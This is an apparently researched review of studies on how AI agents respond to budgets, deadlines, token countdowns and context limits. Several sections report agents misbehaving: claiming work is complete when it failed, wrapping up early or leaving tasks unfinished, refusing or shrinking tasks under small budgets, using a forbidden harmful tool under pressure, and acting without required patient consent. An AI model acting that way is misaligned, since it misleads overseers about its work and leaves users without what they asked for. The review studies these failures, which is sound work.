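The agents could recognise a useless result. At each step, the researchers copied the conversation and asked the model in the copy whether the last result was useful, so the question didn't affect the run. The models rated a failing tool's results useless 97% to 100% of the time. Yet after five such ratings in a row, five of the seven models answered at most 7% of questions and kept searching on the rest. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached that point on 284 questions and used up its budget on 282 of them. When the harness made it answer at that point instead, it got 114 right, using what it already knew.

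To find out what made agents stop, Zhang and colleagues used what they call the time-matched contrast, written Δ. It compares decisions at the same step of a run:

Δ = P(answer | every result so far was useless) − P(answer | the latest result was useless, but an earlier one was useful)

"Useless" and "useful" here are the agent's own judgments. For example, after four results, one agent may have judged all four useless, while another judged the second useful and the last two useless. If agents stop because bad results pile up, the first agent should be more likely to answer, and Δ is positive. If they stop at a fixed step or at the deadline, both agents are equally likely to answer, and Δ is zero. A negative Δ means that agents answer more often when they have already found something useful. This can be sensible, but it isn't a reaction to a broken tool.

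The comparison has to be at the same step because long streaks of useless results also occur late in a run. Without this control, a simulated agent that always answers at its sixth action would appear to respond to the evidence. The calculation leaves out the final action, when an agent has to answer or fail.

### Answering at the deadline

In the budget condition, the prompt stated the limit of eight actions and warned that an unanswered question counts as wrong. A counter after every result showed how many actions remained. With this information, the three smaller models (7 to 8 billion parameters) answered more often when the tool had failed completely, but 51% to 79% of those answers came on the last possible action. Their Δ stayed negative, between −0.10 and −0.20.

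Zhang and colleagues then doubled the limit to 16 actions. On questions where the tool never worked, the results were:

| Model, told its budget | Typical action at which it answered | Tool calls | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8 → 16 | 6.8 → 13.4 | 9.0% → 9.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 → 16 | 7.0 → 14.4 | 5.7% → 5.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 → 16 | 5.8 → 12.0 | 20.3% → 18.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 6 → 7 | 4.6 → 6.7 | 33.0% → 34.7% |

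The smaller models answered later when the deadline was later. Their success didn't improve, as expected with a tool that never recovers, but they used the extra budget even though they had already judged the tool's results useless. The larger Qwen3-32B answered before the deadline, but its Δ was zero, so it was still stopping mostly by time, and it made 46% more calls when the limit doubled.

The deadline effect also appeared when the task was checking factual claims. With a failing tool, the smaller models gave 69% to 96% of their answers on the last action. The main predictions about Δ, which were registered before testing, all held on 300 new questions.

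The same budget counter can be associated with last-minute answers in one model and premature answers in another. In tests where the tool would recover after two failures, Qwen3-32B with its reasoning mode on answered 47% of questions before seeing any real result. This rose to 77% when the prompt also gave the budget.

The budget prompt also told agents that they could answer from their own knowledge. This matters a great deal, because an agent might keep searching simply because it thinks it isn't allowed to answer without evidence. Zhang and colleagues ran a condition with only this permission, which makes it possible to separate the two effects:

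| Model | Tool never works: base / permission / permission and budget | Tool recovers after one failure: base / permission / permission and budget |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.3% / 3.3% / 9.0% | 16.0% / 17.0% / 40.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0% / 1.7% / 5.7% | 37.0% / 36.3% / 39.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.7% / 20.0% / 20.3% | 55.3% / 42.7% / 50.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.7% / 29.0% / 33.0% | 63.0% / 53.3% / 64.3% |

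With the broken tool, permission accounted for nearly all of the gain in the two Qwen3 models. It also made them give up too soon when the tool was about to recover, and adding the budget reversed much or all of this effect. Qwen2.5-7B, which often answered after a single bad result, gained 24 points from the budget information when the tool recovered after one failure. Telling these models they had several actions left seems to have encouraged them to keep trying more than to save actions.

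The warning that unanswered questions count as wrong appeared together with the counter, so some of the remaining effect may come from the warning rather than the counter.

### A price, a stated rule and an enforced rule

Zhang and colleagues also tested a softer cost. On top of the budget prompt, they told agents that a correct answer earned 1 point and each search or lookup cost 0.05. They compared this with a rule to stop searching after five useless results in a row, which in one condition was only written in the prompt. In another, the harness enforced it by removing every action except answering. Average success over the six situations was:

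| Condition | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base prompt | 19.2% | 26.3% | 44.8% | 50.9% |
| Permission only | 21.3% | 26.9% | 42.3% | 51.7% |
| Permission and budget | 32.8% | 31.2% | 46.4% | 58.1% |
| Permission, budget and price | 32.6% | 31.7% | 45.8% | 57.5% |
| Permission and stated rule | 20.6% | 26.7% | 43.9% | 52.6% |
| Enforced rule | 23.7% | 32.8% | 47.4% | 57.2% |
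| Permission, budget and enforced rule | 37.5% | 33.7% | 47.8% | 57.8% |

Adding a price changed the models' behavior little. The smaller models still answered at the deadline, and only Qwen3-32B began to respond to its own judgments, with a Δ of 0.09. No condition had a price without a deadline, so the experiment doesn't show how agents would treat a soft cost alone.

Claude Haiku 4.5 seems to be an exception. With the price in its prompt, it reached 66.3% on 200 questions, compared with 51.8% for the base prompt and 61.1% with the enforced rule. But no run gave it the budget without the price, so the improvement could come from the permission or the deadline. The new runs also handled badly formatted replies better, which gave them a small advantage. Its Δ, here calculated from when the tool failed instead of from the agent's judgments, was close to zero.

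Writing the stopping rule in the prompt only partly worked. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B followed it to some extent (Δ of 0.09 and 0.08), while the other two open models often answered early regardless of the results. Some agents might have lost count, but showing the three smaller models a running total of useless results didn't make them use it to decide when to stop.

When the harness enforced the rule, the models typically answered at the same action whether the limit was 8 or 16. Enforcement produces a high Δ by design (0.33 to 0.37 for the open models) because the harness makes the decision. The meaningful result is the rise in success, which was 2.6 to 9.7 points for the four open models and Claude Haiku 4.5. Claude Sonnet 5's gain of 2.2 points on 100 questions could be chance.

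The budget condition nevertheless did as well as or better than the enforced rule on several models. Zhang and colleagues point out that waiting for a known deadline does not reduce success when calls carry no penalty. If each call loses 0.05 points, the enforced rule suffers mainly because asking the model to judge each result takes another call. The researchers avoided this extra call by having the harness search the agent's written reasoning for phrases that dismiss the last result. Combined with the budget prompt, this method scored higher after penalties than the budget prompt alone for the three smaller models, and the same for Qwen3-32B.

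An enforced rule can also stop a run too early. The threshold of five useless results was chosen for tools that recover after at most three failures. When the tool recovered after five, the rule cut Qwen3-8B's success rate from 41.0% to 19.7% and Qwen3-32B's from 42.7% to 29.0%. Setting such a threshold requires some knowledge of how long real outages last, just as setting a fixed budget requires some knowledge of how long tasks take.

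### A counter that coding agents ignored

Ramp ran GPT-5.4 on SWE-bench Verified tasks in mini-swe-agent, the benchmark and harness that Liu and colleagues used for their coding test. The agents were shown a running count of their 50,000-token budget and warned that exceeding it meant failure, but they never mentioned the budget in over 14,000 messages from several model families. Ramp reported no measurable change in success, spending or the number of turns.

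Ramp then told the agents that their score would fall as they used more tokens, a soft penalty like the price per call. This made no visible difference. In over 5,000 turns, the agents also never used a tool for requesting more budget, although it was available alongside the counter.

The company next made agents choose, at the token limit, between extending their budget and ending the run. Agents chose to extend 97% of the time when extension was the default and 79% of the time when the prompt presented the two options neutrally. They gave coherent reasons in both cases, but an 18-point change from wording alone suggests that those reasons had limited influence on the choice. The agents also had little reason to end the run, since that meant abandoning their task of fixing the issue.

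To remove this conflict of interest, Ramp gave the decision to a separate model, which saw the task, the tokens used, the files changed, and the tests and commands run. The test had 100 stopped runs, half of which would have succeeded with more budget. Approving more budget earned 1 point if the run then succeeded and 0 if it failed, while refusing always earned half a point. Approving was therefore the better choice when the probability of success was above 1/2. Always approving, always refusing and guessing would each be right half the time.

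| What the separate approver saw | Correct decisions across six models |
|---|---|
| The state of the work | 49–67% |
| The same, plus a note that about half of such runs succeed | 52–62% |
| The same state, plus correct advice from "a colleague" | 64–100% |
| The same state, plus wrong advice from "a colleague" | 6–52% |
| The same state, plus this run's probability of success | 100% |

When given only the state of the work, four of the six models scored between 49% and 56%, close to guessing. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 did better, at 65% and 67%. Ramp's table shows that the other four correctly refused 40% to 52% of the runs that were going to fail, which contradicts Ramp's statement that they approved almost every time.

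The models got the perfect scores in the last row when they were told the outcome in advance, as a probability. This shows that they could apply the scoring rule, and that the hard part is judging whether unfinished work will succeed. Real forecasts are much less accurate, so a practical approver would score somewhere between the two extremes.

Ramp, which sells software for controlling company spending, concludes in its report that spending controls should sit outside the agent. Its commercial interest in that conclusion doesn't make the results wrong, but the report gives no success rates or spending figures for the runs with and without the counter, so readers can't check how large an effect the report could have missed. The report's main finding therefore deserves less weight than those of the other two studies, which published tables of their results.

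### Why the results differ

The type of task may be part of the explanation, but it can't be all of it. A search agent can answer at almost any point, while a coding agent has to find the fault, change the code and test it, so it may have little room to economise. This fitted the evidence until Liu and colleagues tested coding too and found their largest gain on the same benchmark and in the same harness that Ramp used.

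Model size explains part of the difference within Zhang and colleagues' experiment, where Qwen3-8B waited for the deadline and Qwen3-32B usually didn't. But it doesn't explain why GPT-5.4 ignored a counter that helped Gemini 3 Flash Preview. Differences in training might explain that. Ramp suggests that models haven't been trained in ways that reward frugality, and training studies find that models not trained to manage a budget overspend even when told what it is. However, the Gemini and Claude models in the Budget Tracker tests did better with the tracker despite having no special training for it.

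The advice attached to the counter is a more promising explanation. Budget Tracker includes advice for each budget level, while Ramp's counter only shows numbers and warns of failure. Both rely on outside counting, and Budget Tracker improved results without the planning module in BATS. The study is therefore weak evidence for the claim Ramp cites it to support, that budgets work only when coupled to external tracking and planning systems. Advice can't be necessary for every effect, because the counter in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* came with no search strategy and still changed when small models answered. Perhaps a bare counter mainly draws attention to the deadline, and advice helps agents spread their effort before it. This is an inference, since none of the three studies compared the same counter with and without advice.

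The consequences described in the prompts don't explain the studies' different results well either. Ramp's warning was the most severe and had the least effect. It is less clear whether the actual consequences explain the difference. If most of the runs with a counter finished within 50,000 tokens, or were too far from finished at that point to be saved, even an agent that heeded the counter had little to gain. In the coding test with Budget Tracker, many runs seem to have been only a few calls short of finishing, and a warning is most useful in that situation.

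The unit of the budget may matter as well. An agent with three calls left can reserve the last one for submitting its work, but 12,000 tokens could cover one more step or ten, and agents forecast their token use poorly. Both counters that changed behavior tracked calls or actions, while the token counter did not change it. The studies differ in many other ways, so the effect of the unit is only a hypothesis. An operator who caps tokens could easily test it by having the harness convert the remaining tokens into an approximate number of steps and show the agent that number instead.

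## Token countdowns and early wrapping up near the context limit

Operators added the counters described in the previous section. Some developers' services also insert a token count into the conversation automatically. Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, and a company that builds on it soon reported that the model sometimes wrapped up its work with plenty of room left in its context window.

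### What Cognition saw in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Cognition's *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) describes how the company adapted its coding agent, Devin, to the new model. As a session neared the end of the context window, the model began to summarise its progress unprompted and became more decisive about making fixes and closing tasks. This is reasonable when the window is almost full, but the model also took shortcuts or left tasks incomplete when it mistakenly treated the window as nearly full. The company called this "context anxiety".

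The model also ran many tool calls in parallel early in the context window and grew more cautious later. Near the end it wrote more notes to files, and it sometimes spent more tokens on summaries than on the problem. It consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left, and stated these wrong estimates very precisely.

Cognition made these observations while building a product and doesn't report how often tasks went unfinished, so its post is better evidence that the behavior exists than of how common it was.

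Cognition first told the model firmly, at the start of the conversation, not to wrap up early. When that wasn't enough, the company added reminders at the end of the prompt. It also switched on a beta 1-million-token context window but still capped usage at 200,000 tokens. This worked unexpectedly well, and the model behaved normally even though it had no more usable room than before.

### The count the model received

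According to the October 2025 version of Anthropic's *Understanding the context window*, the service gave the model the total size of its window at the start of a conversation. After each tool call, it added a line with the tokens used and remaining, such as 35,000 of 200,000 used and 165,000 remaining. The standard total was 200,000 tokens, with 500,000 for enterprise users of Anthropic's own app and 1 million in the beta.

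This probably explains why Cognition's trick worked. After a session had used 150,000 tokens, the countdown would show 50,000 remaining with the standard window and 850,000 with the larger one, even though Cognition was going to stop the session at 200,000 either way.

Anthropic had intended the opposite effect. It wrote that it had trained the model to use the count to persist with a task until the very end, and compared working without a count to competing in a cooking show without a clock.

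The model's underestimates are harder to explain because the service supplies an exact figure after every tool call. Cognition doesn't say whether the model made its wrong estimates between updates or contradicted the latest figure.

### Compaction and context resets

In a post on long-running agents, Anthropic reports the same behavior in its own coding harness, where Sonnet 4.5's tendency to wrap up early was so strong that compaction alone couldn't sustain good work on long tasks. According to Anthropic, the tendency can persist because compaction continues the same agent instead of starting a fresh one.

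A context reset did solve the problem. The harness clears the context window completely and starts a new agent with a structured handover of the previous agent's state and next steps. The new agent has only the information in the handover, and every reset uses extra tokens and adds delay and complexity.

Anthropic doesn't explain why the behavior persists in a compacted conversation. Timing may be part of the reason. Harnesses usually compact when the window is nearly full, and by then an agent that acts on the countdown may have started wrapping up, so its summary could present the work as almost finished. By contrast, an agent that starts after a reset has a nearly empty window and an explicit to-do list. This is a guess, and Anthropic published no comparison that would test it.

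When Anthropic moved to Claude Opus 4.5, it dropped the resets and ran the whole build as one continuous session with automatic compaction. The post says Opus 4.5 "largely removed" the behavior. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* says the behavior was gone and calls the resets "dead weight". Neither account includes measurements. With Opus 4.6, Anthropic also stopped dividing the build into short sprints, expecting the model to stay on course without them.

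It isn't clear whether Opus 4.5 behaved differently because of its training or because of the information it received about its limit. *Context windows*, a later version of Anthropic's documentation, lists Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5 as receiving the automatic count. It lists Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5, Opus 4.7 and later Opus models, and Fable 5, Mythos 5 and their 5.1 versions as not receiving it. Opus 4.5 and 4.6 appear in neither list. If Opus 4.5 received no count, that alone might explain some of the change. An early finish by one of the newer models without a count needs another explanation, unless the operator has supplied a budget.

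### Shortage, mistaken belief and long contexts

An agent's work can get worse near the context limit for at least three reasons, and they call for different remedies:

| Cause | State of the run | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Real shortage | The remaining work doesn't fit in the remaining tokens | More room, a smaller task or a handover |
| Mistaken belief in a shortage | The work fits, but the agent acts as if it doesn't | A correct or more generous count, or reminders to continue |
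| Long context | There is enough room, but the agent makes more errors as the text grows | A shorter context |

Anthropic's documentation uses the term "context rot" for the decline in accuracy and recall as the number of tokens grows. This decline can start well before the limit and doesn't depend on the agent knowing about any limit.

A context reset addresses all three causes, so its success can't show which one was responsible. Compaction also shortens the text, so it should have solved much of the problem if length were the only cause, although a poor summary can introduce its own errors. Cognition's change is more informative because it altered the context limit presented to the model but not the usable space. Sessions could still grow to 200,000 tokens, so the improvement suggests that the cause was a wrong estimate of the remaining room. Confirming this would require running the same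 tasks with both windows and counting the early stops, and Cognition published no such comparison.

This behavior is called "context anxiety", but it isn't evidence that the model feels anything. A model that has learned to finish up when its remaining token count gets low would produce the same text and leave the same tasks unfinished whether or not it had feelings.

### Giving up on answers that would have fit

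A model can also give up for lack of room when its prompt has no mention of a budget. *Lost in Context* (Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks from one peg to another without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 7 disks need 127 moves and 12 need 4,095. The models had to write out every move in a single response, without tools.

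A judge model looked for reasoning that described the full answer as too long to write out. Igbinedion and colleagues attributed a failure to context anxiety if the tested model gave up, claiming it lacked room, and to lack of ability if it tried and got the answer wrong. The table adds each model's output limit and the approximate length of the 12-disk answer, calculated from the study's figures of 13 tokens per move for most models and 25 for Claude models.

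| Model | Failures classed as context anxiety | Output limit | Tokens needed for 12 disks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 73.4% | 64,000 | 102,000 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.3% | 60,000 | 53,000 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 41.6% | 60,000 | 53,000 |
| o4-mini | 19.7% | 128,000 | 53,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.7% | 64,000 | 102,000 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.1% | 65,536 | 53,000 |

Igbinedion and colleagues state that every answer fitted within the models' limits, but by their own figures the answer to the largest puzzle was too long for the two Claude models. A Claude model that said it couldn't list all 4,095 moves was right. DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking would have had under 7,000 tokens left for reasoning, if reasoning counts toward the limit. Some of the refusals on this puzzle were therefore due to a real shortage of tokens. With 10 disks, even a Claude model needs only about 26,000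 tokens, so giving up there for lack of room was a mistake.

Sonnet 3.7, which has no built-in token countdown, gave up far more often than Sonnet 4.5, so a countdown clearly isn't necessary for giving up. The experiment is also weak evidence about the effect of a countdown, because Sonnet 4.5 gets its updates after tool calls and this task had none.

The researchers think that models give up because they overestimate how many tokens a task needs. After each response, they asked the model how many tokens its final answer had used. The estimates were 24% too high when the model had mentioned a lack of room in its reasoning, and 19% too low otherwise. But the model was estimating the length of text it had already written, so the result shows how well models count tokens and is only indirect evidence of how well they forecast them. When other researchers asked agents for forecasts, the agents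 mostly guessed too low.

Igbinedion and colleagues compared responses from the same model with the same number of disks and found that accuracy was 15.3 percentage points lower when the response mentioned a lack of room. Some of this gap is automatic, since a response that doesn't write out the moves can't be correct. The automated detector that labeled the responses also made errors. Checked against human labels for 50 responses, it wrongly flagged 21% of those without the behavior and missed 20% of those with it.

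The researchers reduced the behavior by fine-tuning a smaller model, GPT-OSS-20B, on reasoning from correct solutions that never mentioned a lack of room. On 7-disk puzzles, which were not in the training data, the share of responses with such remarks fell from 63% to 34%, but accuracy rose only from 3.3% to 6.7%, or from one puzzle in 30 to two. On 5-disk puzzles, accuracy rose from 76.7% to 83.3%, while a version trained on all correct reasoning, including reasoning that mentioned a lack of room, fell to 46.7%. The filtering seems to matter, but these tests are too small to show how much of its ability the model had left unused.

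### Anthropic's task budgets

For most of its newer models, Anthropic has replaced the automatic count with an optional one that the operator sets. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes this feature, which has been in beta since 2026. The operator sets an allowance of at least 20,000 tokens for everything the agent does in response to one user message, however many requests that takes. Anthropic's servers then insert a running countdown that the model can read but the operator can't.

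A task budget is meant to help the agent pace itself and finish with a summary or progress report, instead of being cut off in the middle of an action. The model also thinks less as the budget runs down, so some loss of thoroughness is by design. Anthropic publishes no comparison of success rates with and without a task budget.

The budget covers the model's thinking, tool calls and written answers, as well as the results that tools return. Each of these counts once, however often the harness resends it. In Anthropic's example, an agent with 100,000 tokens checks a code repository for security problems:

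| Request | New tool results | Tokens the model generates | Counted against the budget | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 95,000 |
| 2 | 2,800 | 4,000 | 6,800 | 88,200 |
| 3 | 1,200 | 6,000 | 7,200 | 81,000 |

A task budget measures new work fairly well but is a poor guide to the bill. The agent uses 19,000 tokens of its budget, while the harness sends about 20,820 tokens over the three requests, most of them repeats. The gap grows quickly in longer runs. The 50-step run at the start of this report would use about 100,000 tokens of a task budget, but its billed input would be 2.55 million tokens.

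Because the budget is advisory, the model may exceed it when stopping in the middle of an action would do more harm than finishing. A separate setting, max_tokens, cuts off a response at a set length, and Anthropic recommends combining the two for a hard cap on cost. However, max_tokens applies to each request separately, so an agent that makes 20 requests with a ceiling of 128,000 could generate 2.56 million tokens without exceeding it. An operator who needs a firm limit on the whole run has to enforce one in the harness.

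### Two ways a task budget can end work early

The June 2026 version of Anthropic's *Task budgets* warns that operators can accidentally make the countdown fall too fast. Operators can't see the countdown, so they may keep their own tally and send the server an updated "remaining" figure with each request. If they also resend the full history, the server counts those tokens too, and the model wraps up earlier than it needs to.

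The size of the error follows from how the server counts. Suppose the budget is B and the agent has used S tokens. The countdown should show B − S. If the operator has already subtracted S, and the server subtracts the same S again from the history, the model reads:

(B − S) − S = B − 2S

With this mistake, the countdown reaches zero when the agent has used half its budget. In the security example, if the operator sent 88,200 with the third request, the model's countdown would end at about 69,200 instead of 81,000. Changing the figure also invalidates cached text, so the mistake makes the run more expensive as well as shorter.

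The "remaining" setting is meant for operators whose own code replaces part of the history with a summary. The server can't count messages it no longer receives, so the operator has to subtract the tokens they used. For example, if the removed messages used 45,000 tokens of a 128,000-token budget, the operator should send 83,000 and keep sending that number until the code next removes messages. Operators who resend the full history should leave the setting out.

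A follow-up message could cause a similar problem. Anthropic states that a new user message starts a fresh budget, but that the countdown still includes earlier history that remains in the context. This implies that an agent that stopped because its budget ran out might restart with a countdown close to zero when the user sends "Continue".

The other documented failure comes from a budget that is obviously too small. Anthropic's example is 20,000 tokens for a coding task that would take several hours. The model may refuse the task, drastically reduce its scope, or stop early with a partial result. If operators see unexpected refusals, Anthropic advises raising the budget before changing anything else. To choose a budget, it recommends first measuring token use on typical tasks without one, then starting near the 99th percentile, a level that only one run in a hundred exceeds.

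Here the shortage is real, and stopping may be the right response. But agents forecast their token use poorly, so some refusals will be wrong in less obvious cases. Anthropic doesn't say how often this happens.

### Rushing under stated scarcity

If a low count is enough to make agents rush, then stating a small budget should change their work even when nobody enforces it. Nabi, Ul Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, tested this on short program-repair tasks. They also included a placebo, a neutral sentence saying that the task was one item in a batch of automated evaluations. In the main experiment, agents made 544 runs in each condition, with a budget of 1,532 tokens:

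| Budget enforced? | Sentence added to the prompt | Tasks solved | Average tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | None | 73.5% | 10,088 |
| No | Budget | 76.5% | 9,281 |
| Yes | None | 53.5% | 630 |
| Yes | Neutral | 60.7% | 602 |
| Yes | Budget | 57.9% | 609 |

When the budget wasn't enforced, the agents didn't rush. They solved about as many tasks as agents that didn't know about a budget, and in 121 runs they continued until they hit a 40,000-token safety limit they hadn't been told about, which was about 26 times the stated budget.

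When the budget was enforced, telling agents what it was didn't help. Agents that knew the budget solved 2.8 percentage points fewer tasks than agents given the neutral sentence, but this difference could be chance (95% confidence interval −6.2 to +0.7). With a tighter cap, the difference was 4.2 points, which was barely statistically significant. Showing a countdown at every turn made no substantial difference.

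The neutral sentence raised success by 7.2 points over a silent cap. The Budget Tracker experiments in the previous section had no placebo, so part of the tracker's benefit might come from having any extra text in the prompt.

These agents had little opportunity to rush, though, because they submitted a complete program at every turn and the main budget allowed roughly two attempts. Nabi and colleagues also used two fairly small open models, while Anthropic trained Sonnet 4.5 specifically to use a countdown. The results don't rule out that a model like Sonnet 4.5 might rush in a session of several hours.

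An unconfirmed experiment with Sonnet 4.5 itself also found little harm. In *Does Claude get desperate when it's running out of tokens?*, the blogger wonderingaboutai told the model that it had about 500 tokens left to respond, but didn't enforce the limit. The model still passed every check, although its ratio of planning to code fell by about 35%. When the blogger imposed a real limit of 250 tokens without telling the model, 82% of responses were cut off. Each combination of task and condition had only 5 or 10 trials, and answers were graded by keyword matching. The post also gives a second-hand account of Anthropic research on an internal pattern labelled "desperate", but the blogger's tests looked only at outputs and can't show that such a pattern caused them.

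Wording may affect agents more than numbers do. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026), agents negotiated against a real clock. Some saw the seconds remaining at every turn, while others saw only a repeated message that the deadline was approaching and they should act with urgency. The message changed their behavior more than the countdown did, even though it didn't include the time left. Operators who add urgent language to a counter might therefore make agents rush when the number alone would not.

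Two other studies put agents under pressure but don't isolate the effect of scarcity on the quality of their work. *BazaarBench* (2026) simulated an online marketplace, where agents made 1,921 deals under deadline pressure and 1,457 without it. The share of completed sales linked to a failure by the seller rose from 14% to 19%, and in nearly all of these cases under the deadline, the seller had also promised the item to someone else. But the agents with a deadline were also told to meet trading targets, which could explain both changes.

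*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) varied six kinds of pressure on agents, including limited time and limited resources. Each agent had two tools for the same job, a permitted one that always returned an error and a harmful one it was instructed not to use. All six kinds of pressure made agents more likely to choose the harmful tool, including those unrelated to scarcity, such as a chance to gain power. This rule-breaking is different from hurrying or leaving work unfinished.

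Agents don't always respond to a deadline by speeding up. Kumar, Abebe and colleagues (2026), in *SCARCE*, had five coding agents rebuild programs while sharing a single machine. The agents bid credits for time on it, and waiting in the queue used up their private deadlines. In one experiment the deadlines ranged from 10 to 25 minutes. The agents, all running GLM-5.3, did four tasks in a row and kept their memory from one to the next:

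| Task | Average bid, near deadline | Average bid, more time left | Seconds requested, near deadline | Seconds requested, more time left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | 46 | 92 | 70 |
| 2 | 131 | 39 | 78 | 72 |
| 3 | 70 | 225 | 70 | 131 |
| 4 | 219 | 236 | 89 | 125 |

In the first two tasks, agents near their deadline bid two to three times as much as the others. They bid much less than the others in the third task and slightly less in the fourth. One agent bid nothing because its slot would have come too late to use. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the agents had learned to judge when they could no longer finish, and let the others go ahead.

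A simpler explanation may be that agents that bid heavily at first had fewer credits later, if unspent credits carried over between tasks. The results also come from one model, without margins of error, and the gap in bids had almost closed by the fourth task. Kumar and colleagues measured how agents competed for time but didn't compare the programs that urgent and relaxed agents produced, so their results don't show whether the urgent agents did worse work.

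## Stopping early and claiming completion with budget left

Some agents wrap up early because their context seems full, but much unfinished work has a different cause. In three 2026 studies, agents could check their remaining time, money or actions, yet most failed attempts ended well before the limit. Many of the agents reported that the work was complete.

### Coding agents with an hour to spare

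*Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) tested agents on 69 long programming tasks, each taking one codebase through 5 to 15 engineering requests. One task asks for an interpreter for the Lua programming language, then for upgrades to four later versions of Lua. The paper calls each request a "step", but "stage" is clearer here because each involves many calls to the model. Every stage starts from the code the agent left at the end of the previous one.

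Agents had two, three or four hours per stage and could read the remaining time from a timer in the workspace. When an agent stopped or ran out of time, a separate program graded its code, mostly with hidden tests.

Nine models attempted every task four times, and about 65% of the stages failed. Only 12% of the failures came within five minutes of the time limit. For six of the models, the median failed stage used 24% to 37% of the time allowed, leaving 77 to 93 minutes unused. The exceptions were Qwen 3.8 Max, which used up its time in 39% of its failed stages, and MiMo 2.6 Pro, which did so in 24%.

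Zeng and colleagues sampled 2,157 final reports from passed and failed stages to see why agents stopped. Claude Opus 5.5 sorted the reports without being told which model had written each one or whether the stage had passed.

| Final report on a failed stage | Share of failed stages |
|---|---|
| Describes the stage as complete and names no problem | 52% |
| Names a failing check or missing feature, but stops anyway | 26% |
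| Gives the time limit as a reason for stopping | 3% |
| No final report | 19% |

The last group probably includes many of the runs that the time limit cut off. In the second group, agents typically had 66 minutes left to work on the problems they had just listed.

A report of completion with no problems was weak evidence of success. Agents gave one in 73% of the stages they passed and 52% of those they failed, so the share of these reports that were false is:

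(0.65 × 0.52) / (0.65 × 0.52 + 0.35 × 0.73) ≈ 57%

Agents failed 65% of stages overall, 57% of those they reported as complete, and about 77% of those that ended any other way. A report of completion was therefore only weak evidence of success, but the models differed a lot. Claude Opus 5.5 failed 43% of its stages overall and 26% of those it reported as complete, so its reports were informative. Grok 4.7 failed 86% overall and 82% of those it reported as complete.

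Some of these reports were false only by a strict standard. About a fifth of the stages ask the agent to speed up existing code, and the agent fails unless its code runs faster than a reference solution. In 88% of the failures on these stages, the code gave correct output but wasn't fast enough. Errors also carry over from one stage to the next, so one early defect could lead to several false reports in a row. Agents passed 70.2% of stages that followed a success and 14.1% of those that followed a failure.

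Agents usually stopped once the public tests, or tests they had written themselves, passed. An agent that has misread a specification tends to write tests with the same mistake, so its faulty work passes them. In runs that passed the same stages, agents more often checked their work against something independent. On a task about TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in a run where it built an outside test suite from available packages and fixed the bugs it found, while Gemini 4 Argon failed in a run where it tested against only one existing implementation.

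Passing and failing sessions by the same model on the same stage lasted about equally long, with a median ratio of 1.05. Zeng and colleagues say they can't tell whether a larger budget would help, because failing agents seldom use up the budget they have. The cap can't have directly caused many failures, since few failing sessions came near it and the grader accepted whatever code existed when time ran out.

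### Cases closed with work still open

Early stopping is also common outside programming. *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) turned 47 real cases of patient advocacy into simulations. In one, a patient needs a new walker, and the agent has to find out who will pay, get a prescription and arrange delivery, while getting the patient's consent where necessary.

Each run allowed 150 actions, and the prompt showed how many remained. At the limit, the simulation stopped all work on the case but still let the agent submit a final summary. Each of the 14 models ran three times on each case, for 1,974 runs in total.

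In 1,053 runs, the agent missed at least one required outcome. It ended 744 of these runs itself by calling a tool named "finish", and only 219 reached the action limit. The other 90 ended some other way, perhaps because of a separate limit of 300 model responses. Agents that finished early had nearly always started the work, since 97% of their runs included at least one operation that could change the case.

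How runs typically ended depended on the model. Gemini 3.7 Flash used about 46 actions per case, and none of its 87 incomplete runs reached the 150-action limit. Inkling, from Thinking Machines Lab, reached the limit in 54% of its runs. A higher limit might help Inkling but probably not Gemini 3.7 Flash.

To test whether 150 actions were enough, Vasudevan and colleagues gave two models a verified route through each case and kept the limit the same. The share of runs that reached every required outcome rose from 38% to 97% for Gemini 3.7 Flash and from 52% to 98% for Muse Spark 1.2. Both models could do the work within the limit once they knew what the work was. Without the route, they often stopped before discovering what remained to be done.

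Reviewers then read the final summaries without knowing which model wrote them or how the runs were graded. They found 717 summaries that clearly claimed completion, and 233 of these (32%) came from runs with required outcomes missing. Claude Opus 5's clear claims were correct 88% of the time, and Claude Haiku 4.5's were correct 30% of the time. The count excludes the 34% of all summaries that reported both finished and unfinished work.

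The 32% figure is somewhat uncertain because the first two reviewers agreed only moderately (Cohen's kappa of 0.48, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement), and others had to settle their differences. The agents also never saw the list of required outcomes. In 330 of the incomplete runs that ended before the limit, the only thing missing was a fact, a document or a status the agent should have obtained. A false claim of completion could therefore be relatively mild, such as when an agent arranged delivery of the walker but never checked that it had arrived.

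Fewer runs failed for the patient-advocacy agents than for the coding agents, and the reviewers set aside every ambiguous summary, so the two percentages don't show that the patient-advocacy agents were more honest.

Vasudevan and colleagues also cite a 2026 paper by Laksh Advani on simulated customer service. False success accounted for 45% to 48% of failures when only the agent could change things, but 3% when the customer could too. Perhaps a customer who takes part notices when something hasn't worked.

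A shortage of actions doesn't seem to explain rule-breaking in BABA-Bench either. Among runs that reached every required outcome, the first action without the necessary permission came a median of 42% of the way through. Runs that broke a rule averaged 80 steps, compared with 56 for runs that followed the procedure.

### Research agents that left most of their money unspent

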